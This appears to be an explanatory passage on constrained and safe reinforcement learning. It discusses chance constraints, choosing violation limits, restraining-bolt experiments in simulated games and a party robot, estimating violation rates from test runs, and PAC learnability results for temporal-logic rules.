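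Some hosts would accept a few violations but not a disastrous evening. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) study limits that require an episode's total cost to stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ. Their method adds the remaining budget to the state, rounding the budget down and each cost up so that rounding can only make the limit stricter. They prove that the method needs close to the fewest samples possible, but they assume a planner that can solve the resulting problem, and solving it may take too long in practice.

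When violations are whole events, an automaton can count them. The rule "at most two extra drinks" has a five-state automaton. Applying the any-violation cost to that automaton limits the probability of a third extra drink, and the problem is again an ordinary constrained MDP.

Discounting weakens all these limits. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen at step 230 has a discounted cost of just under 0.1, so it satisfies a limit of 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the same is true of a violation at step 22. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) interprets the discounted cost as a weighted average of the failure probabilities over different time horizons. The discounted cost is in effect the probability of a violation before a random stopping time, which for γ = 0.99 comes after about 100 steps on average.

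*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids the problem with "eventual discounting", which counts a violation the same whenever it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) keeps discounting in the agent's value estimates but adjusts the multiplier according to the undiscounted cost of each training episode. If the algorithm only accepts a discounted limit and no violation can come later than step *T*, setting *d* = δγ^*T* keeps the probability of a violation at or below δ. For γ = 0.99, *T* = 100 and δ = 0.1, this gives *d* = 0.037. This limit is cautious because an agent whose violations all come early has to keep their probability below 3.7%.

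### Limits that no policy can meet

If every policy has a cost above *d*, the problem has no solution. The measured cost is then above the limit in every round, so the multiplier rises without bound, and the agent eventually ignores its task and only minimises violations. Many programs cap the multiplier, which leaves the agent with a large fixed penalty and a cost still above the limit.

Limits that are each reasonable can be impossible to meet together. The merchant in the earlier invented example could stay home and miss the deadline, take a direct route through one dangerous area, or take a rich route through two. Every trip enters at least one dangerous area, so the expected numbers of missed deadlines and dangerous areas entered add up to at least 1. The merchant therefore can't meet a limit of 0.1 on missed deadlines and 0.5 on dangerous areas entered.

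Minimising the cost alone, without the task reward, shows whether the limit can be met. Xuan and Wang's program does this first and stops if the requirement cannot be met. On their grid, no policy could reach C with a probability above 0.64. Without a model, the designer can train an agent on the cost alone, although a poor result may only mean that the agent learned badly. Exploration should be off when measuring the cost, because exploratory violations alone can exceed a small limit.

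### Choosing the limit

The agent will break a rule up to the permitted limit whenever doing so increases its reward. If the risky policy earned 1.01 instead of 3, the best policy within the limit would still break the rule at one party in ten, for an extra reward of 0.001. A penalty of 2 would have stopped it completely. With limits of 0.1 missed deadlines and one dangerous area, the merchant does best to stay home 10% of the time, which lowers the average danger enough to allow the rich route on another 10% of trips. This policy earns 41 on average, compared with 40 for always taking the direct route, but few rule-writers would have wanted it.

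The limit should therefore be the number of violations that the author would accept even if those violations gained almost nothing. It helps to solve the problem for a range of limits and plot the reward against them. Xuan and Wang did this for 65 requirements in about 0.13 seconds. Requiring the robot to reach C with a probability of up to about 0.21 did not reduce its chance of completing the task, because the unconstrained policy already met that requirement. Beyond that, each increase lowered the chance. The multiplier is the slope of this curve. In the two-policy example it is 2, so tightening the limit from 0.10 to 0.09 reduces the reward by 0.02. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that a large multiplier is a sign that the agent is giving up a lot of reward for slightly fewer violations.

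Very small limits are hard to train for. Suppose the limit is one violation in 1,000 episodes, the agent is exactly at the limit, and the algorithm updates the multiplier after every 100 episodes. About 90% of the batches contain no violation, so the multiplier drifts down. In the other batches, the measured rate is at least ten times the limit, so the multiplier jumps. If the limit is zero, the multiplier can never fall, because the cost cannot be negative, so every accidental violation during exploration raises it permanently. When the goal is no violations, blocking the forbidden actions is the better approach, if the sensors and the environment allow it.

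## Testing a restrained agent: the game and robot experiments

In 2019 De Giacomo and colleagues tested whether agents trained with their restraining bolts followed the rules, using three games and a serving robot, all in simulation. They left out the results for the Minecraft-like game, adding them in their 2020 restatement.

| Domain | The agent perceives | The bolt perceives | Rule | Training time | Final score |
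|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Position of the paddle, position and direction of the ball | Which bricks remain | Clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes (can fire), 1 hour (cannot) | All columns, in order |
| Sapientino | Its position and heading | The colour of its cell, and whether it has just beeped | Visit two cells of each colour, or all three, with the colours in a set order | 3 minutes (two cells), 1 hour (three cells) | 14 or 21 cells |
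| Cocktail party | Its own position, and where the items and people are | Each guest's identity, age and items received | One drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes | 4 deliveries |
| Minecraft-like game | Its position and heading | Resources collected and tools used | Complete ten tasks, and never try to collect or use something that isn't there | 5 minutes (moves in any direction), 15 minutes (has to turn) | 10 tasks |

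The score measures how much of the rule the agent completes with exploration switched off. Sapientino has seven colours with three cells each, which gives the totals of 14 and 21. A score of 4 at the party means each guest got one drink and one snack.

All the agents learned with *n*-step Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning. Its target adds up the next *n* rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

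*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γ^(*n*−1) *r*ₙ + γ^*n* *Q*(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

With *n* = 100, the reward for clearing a column immediately affects the estimates for actions up to 100 steps earlier, which helps when the bolt rarely gives rewards. Unlike Q-learning, Sarsa uses the action *a*ₙ that the agent takes, even when that action is exploratory. These agents explored 20% of the time, so they learned the values of a policy that includes frequent random moves. The best policy under those conditions may not be the best one once exploration stops, which is another reason the runs don't test the optimality result.

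### One bolt, two agents

The two Breakout agents had the same rule, to clear the columns in order, but different actions. One could fire straight up, so it only had to stand under the correct column and shoot. The other had to steer the ball with the paddle. Both learned to follow the rule, but the agent that could fire trained for five minutes on a wall of 24 bricks, while the other trained for an hour on a wall of 20. A bolt can therefore be moved to another agent unchanged, but the new agent has to learn its own way of following the rule, which can take much longer.

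An agent can also work with a different bolt. The agent in the Minecraft-like game has the same features and learning algorithm as the Sapientino robot, but it has actions for collecting resources and using tools, and its bolt contains new formulas. It learned all ten tasks.

### How strong the evidence is

The experiments show that an agent can learn to follow a bolt, but not how reliably. The time limits guaranteed a compliant policy, so the experiments did not test whether training would produce one. The researchers show one training run for each configuration and give no violation counts. The domains are also small. A robot on Sapientino's 5-by-7 grid with four headings has only 140 states of its own.

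Most of the rules also make the agent give up little reward. In Breakout, for example, the agent is rewarded for every brick it hits, and the rule only fixes the order of the columns. WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, a web page documenting later runs in the same games, describes a version of Sapientino in which the agent loses a point for beeping on a blank cell or one it has already visited. The bolt's rule forbids the same beeps, which the agent already had a reason to avoid. The party is a better test of restraint, because without the bolt a robot rewarded for each delivery would keep serving the nearest guest.

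De Giacomo and colleagues did not compare the bolt with a shield or with constrained learning. Varricchione and colleagues later compared it with a mask.

### Learning a bolt from another agent

A bolt's author may recognise good behaviour but be unable to write a rule for it. In *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (2020), De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues learned an automaton from the traces of one agent, the expert, and used it in a bolt for another agent. The expert labels each of its runs as good or bad. The bolt's sensors record the same runs as sequences of fluents, so the second agent does not need to interpret the expert's states or actions.

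The experts played easier versions of the games than the learners did. In Breakout, the expert perceived only the paddle's position and broke bricks by shooting them, while the learner had to use a ball. In Sapientino, the expert could move in any direction, while the learner had to turn. In the Minecraft-like game, the expert could jump straight to any resource or tool.

The automaton came from L*, an algorithm that normally queries a teacher about whether particular traces are good and whether a proposed automaton is right. The teacher answers the second kind of query with "yes" or a counterexample. Here a program acted as the teacher, using the recorded runs. It classified a trace as good unless it was labelled bad in the records, and it accepted the first automaton that agreed with every label. Stopping there favours small automata, which are more likely to generalise. Requiring the automaton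 to match all the program's answers would have produced one that accepted everything except the recorded bad traces.

This default is risky for prohibitions. Suppose the host records many evenings of good and bad service, but a minor never gets a beer in any of them. The program would then classify any evening when a minor does get one as good, and the learned automaton might allow it. The traces therefore need to include examples of every kind of violation that matters. According to WhiteMech, each game had only one distinct good trace, such as "red, green, blue", and various bad ones. The researchers also removed every step at which no fluent was true. An automaton learned from such traces cannot express a deadline like "within ten steps", because the idle steps are missing.

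De Giacomo and colleagues report that the learner mastered the task in all three games, but they give no figures. Because they had labelled the traces with their own formula, they could check the trained learner against that formula instead of the learned automaton. This is the right test, since a policy can satisfy a faulty automaton and still break the intended rule. Someone who starts with demonstrations has no such formula and would have to set aside some labelled traces to test the automaton.

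### From simulation to a physical robot

None of these papers reports a test on a physical robot. The party robot trained in an abstract simulator modelled on RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. De Giacomo and colleagues also presented a demonstration at ICAPS 2019. Their 2020 restatement cites that demonstration for the same use cases but describes only simulated results.

Manganaris and colleagues used a physical robot in 2025, with constrained learning instead of a bolt. Their robot arm had to reach three points in order inside a storage cabinet without touching the wall or the table. They trained the policy in a simulator whose geometry matched the cabinet exactly. It succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs, and they then ran it on the real arm. The experiment shows that the policy can transfer to a real arm, but they don't report how often it succeeded there.

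They also compared their method with two others that discourage violations through the reward or by ending the episode. The table gives success rates on a task where simulated robots had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden area.

| Robot | Constrained learning | Penalty of 1,000 per unsafe step | Reward machine, with episodes ending at a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point that moves in a plane | 100% | 0% | 4% |
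| Quadcopter | 95% | 15% | 3% |
| Four-legged robot | 85% | 9% | 4% |

The reward-machine results are little evidence about safety, because those agents hardly ever reached two goals in order even with no forbidden area. The agents trained with penalties reached both in 91% to 99% of runs without a forbidden area, so the forbidden area caused their failures. But the researchers took the size of the penalty from an existing implementation, and a penalty that is too large can prevent learning. The constrained agents also had help finding their goals, because the algorithm relabelled failed attempts as if the place the agent reached had been the goal. Without this relabelling, their average success rate across tasks fell from 92% to 13%. The comparison is therefore evidence against the one fixed penalty tested, but it doesn't rule out bolts with a well-chosen penalty.

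### Calculating the violation rate

With an accurate model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's fluents, a designer can compute how often a finished policy breaks the rule. Once the policy is fixed, the model gives a probability for each move between product states. (Here a product state includes the fluents.) The probability *x* of eventually breaking the rule from a state *z* then satisfies

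*x*(*z*) = Σ *P*(*z*′ | *z*) *x*(*z*′)

where *x* is 1 in a violated state and 0 in any state from which a violation is impossible. A probabilistic model checker solves these equations for all the states together.

Suppose a minor has ordered a drink and the robot reaches for the juice. It gets juice 90% of the time and nothing 9.9% of the time, in which case it tries again. The other 0.1% of the time, it picks up a beer and delivers it. The probability *x* that the robot delivers a beer satisfies *x* = 0.001 + 0.099*x*, so *x* is about 0.0011, or one violation in 900 deliveries. This answer is exact for the model, but a model that leaves out the chance of picking up a beer would give zero.

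### Estimating it from test runs

Designers who lack such a model have to run the policy and count violations. If each episode has a probability *p* of a violation, *n* independent episodes all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest violation rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Ten thousand episodes without a violation therefore support a violation rate below about 0.03%. (The figure of 0.04% given earlier for shields comes from a slightly wider two-sided interval.) A single violation in those episodes would raise the bound to about 0.05%. To support a rate below one in a million, the designer would need three million episodes without a violation. The 16 successful runs of the simulated arm support only a failure rate below 17%.

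Test runs on a physical robot are slow. Ten thousand three-hour parties would take almost three and a half years, so large samples usually have to come from a simulator. The bound covers only the conditions tested, and if the runs are simulated, it applies only to the simulated world.

The episodes also have to be independent. WhiteMech describes its Breakout game as deterministic, so an agent that no longer explores plays an identical game every time it starts from the same position. One game is enough to establish whether the agent complies from that position, and the designer has to vary the start to learn anything more.

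A bound for one trained agent does not apply to the next one, because random differences in training can lead to different policies. If five training runs all produce compliant agents, the upper bound on the share of future runs that would fail is 45% at the same confidence level. The Pac-Man study allowed for this by training 20 agents per setting. A designer who uses test results to choose among several policies also needs fresh episodes for the final estimate, because the chosen policy may have scored well by chance.

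### Guarantees before any test

A learning algorithm that guarantees a good policy after a known number of steps would be better still. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For any ε and δ, the algorithm must come within ε of the best achievable result with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the size of the problem, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

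Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that this is impossible for most temporal-logic formulas over infinite traces. An example with two buttons illustrates their argument. Each press of the first button has a probability *p* of opening a door to the goal, and each press of the second has the same probability of opening a trapdoor. Otherwise nothing happens. The rule requires the agent to reach the goal eventually. An agent that keeps pressing the first button is certain to succeed, and one that keeps pressing the second is certain to fail.

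Until something opens, the agent has no information about which button is which. Yang and colleagues show that it needs at least

*N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

presses to choose correctly with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 presses if *p* is 0.001 and 1.6 million if *p* is one in a million. The number of states and buttons is the same in both cases, so no sample size fixed in advance is enough for every *p*. The same example works for the rule "never fall through the trapdoor".

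Their theorem states that a formula is PAC-learnable exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), published at the same time, proves that no PAC algorithm exists for rules that require an agent to avoid something forever or to reach something eventually. These results rule out a guarantee that holds in every environment, but an agent may still learn such a rule in a particular one. A guarantee is also possible if the designer knows a lower limit on the transition probabilities.

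Many researchers have turned to finite versions of temporal logic because infinite-horizon properties are hard to learn, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026). Finite traces alone do not remove this difficulty, because LTLf traces can be of any finite length, as *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes. An agent that can press buttons with no time limit still faces it.

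A limit on episode length helps, and the 2019 experiments had one. Suppose the agent gets at most 100 presses and *p* is one in a million. Even with the correct button, the agent then reaches the goal in only about one episode in 10,000, so choosing the wrong one lowers the success rate by 0.0001. If *p* is large enough to matter within 100 presses, the agent will see a door or trapdoor open after a reasonable number of episodes. This takes more samples when episodes are longer.

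Discounting has a similar effect because it gives distant events little weight. Alur and colleagues note that efficient PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards. Yang and colleagues list the restraining bolt among the objectives whose learnability had yet to be studied, but these algorithms should cover it whenever the agent's state and the automaton states together form an ordinary MDP. However, the algorithms only guarantee near-optimal total reward. If the penalty is 10 and ε is 0.1, a policy that breaks the rule in 1% of episodes can still count as approximately optimal.
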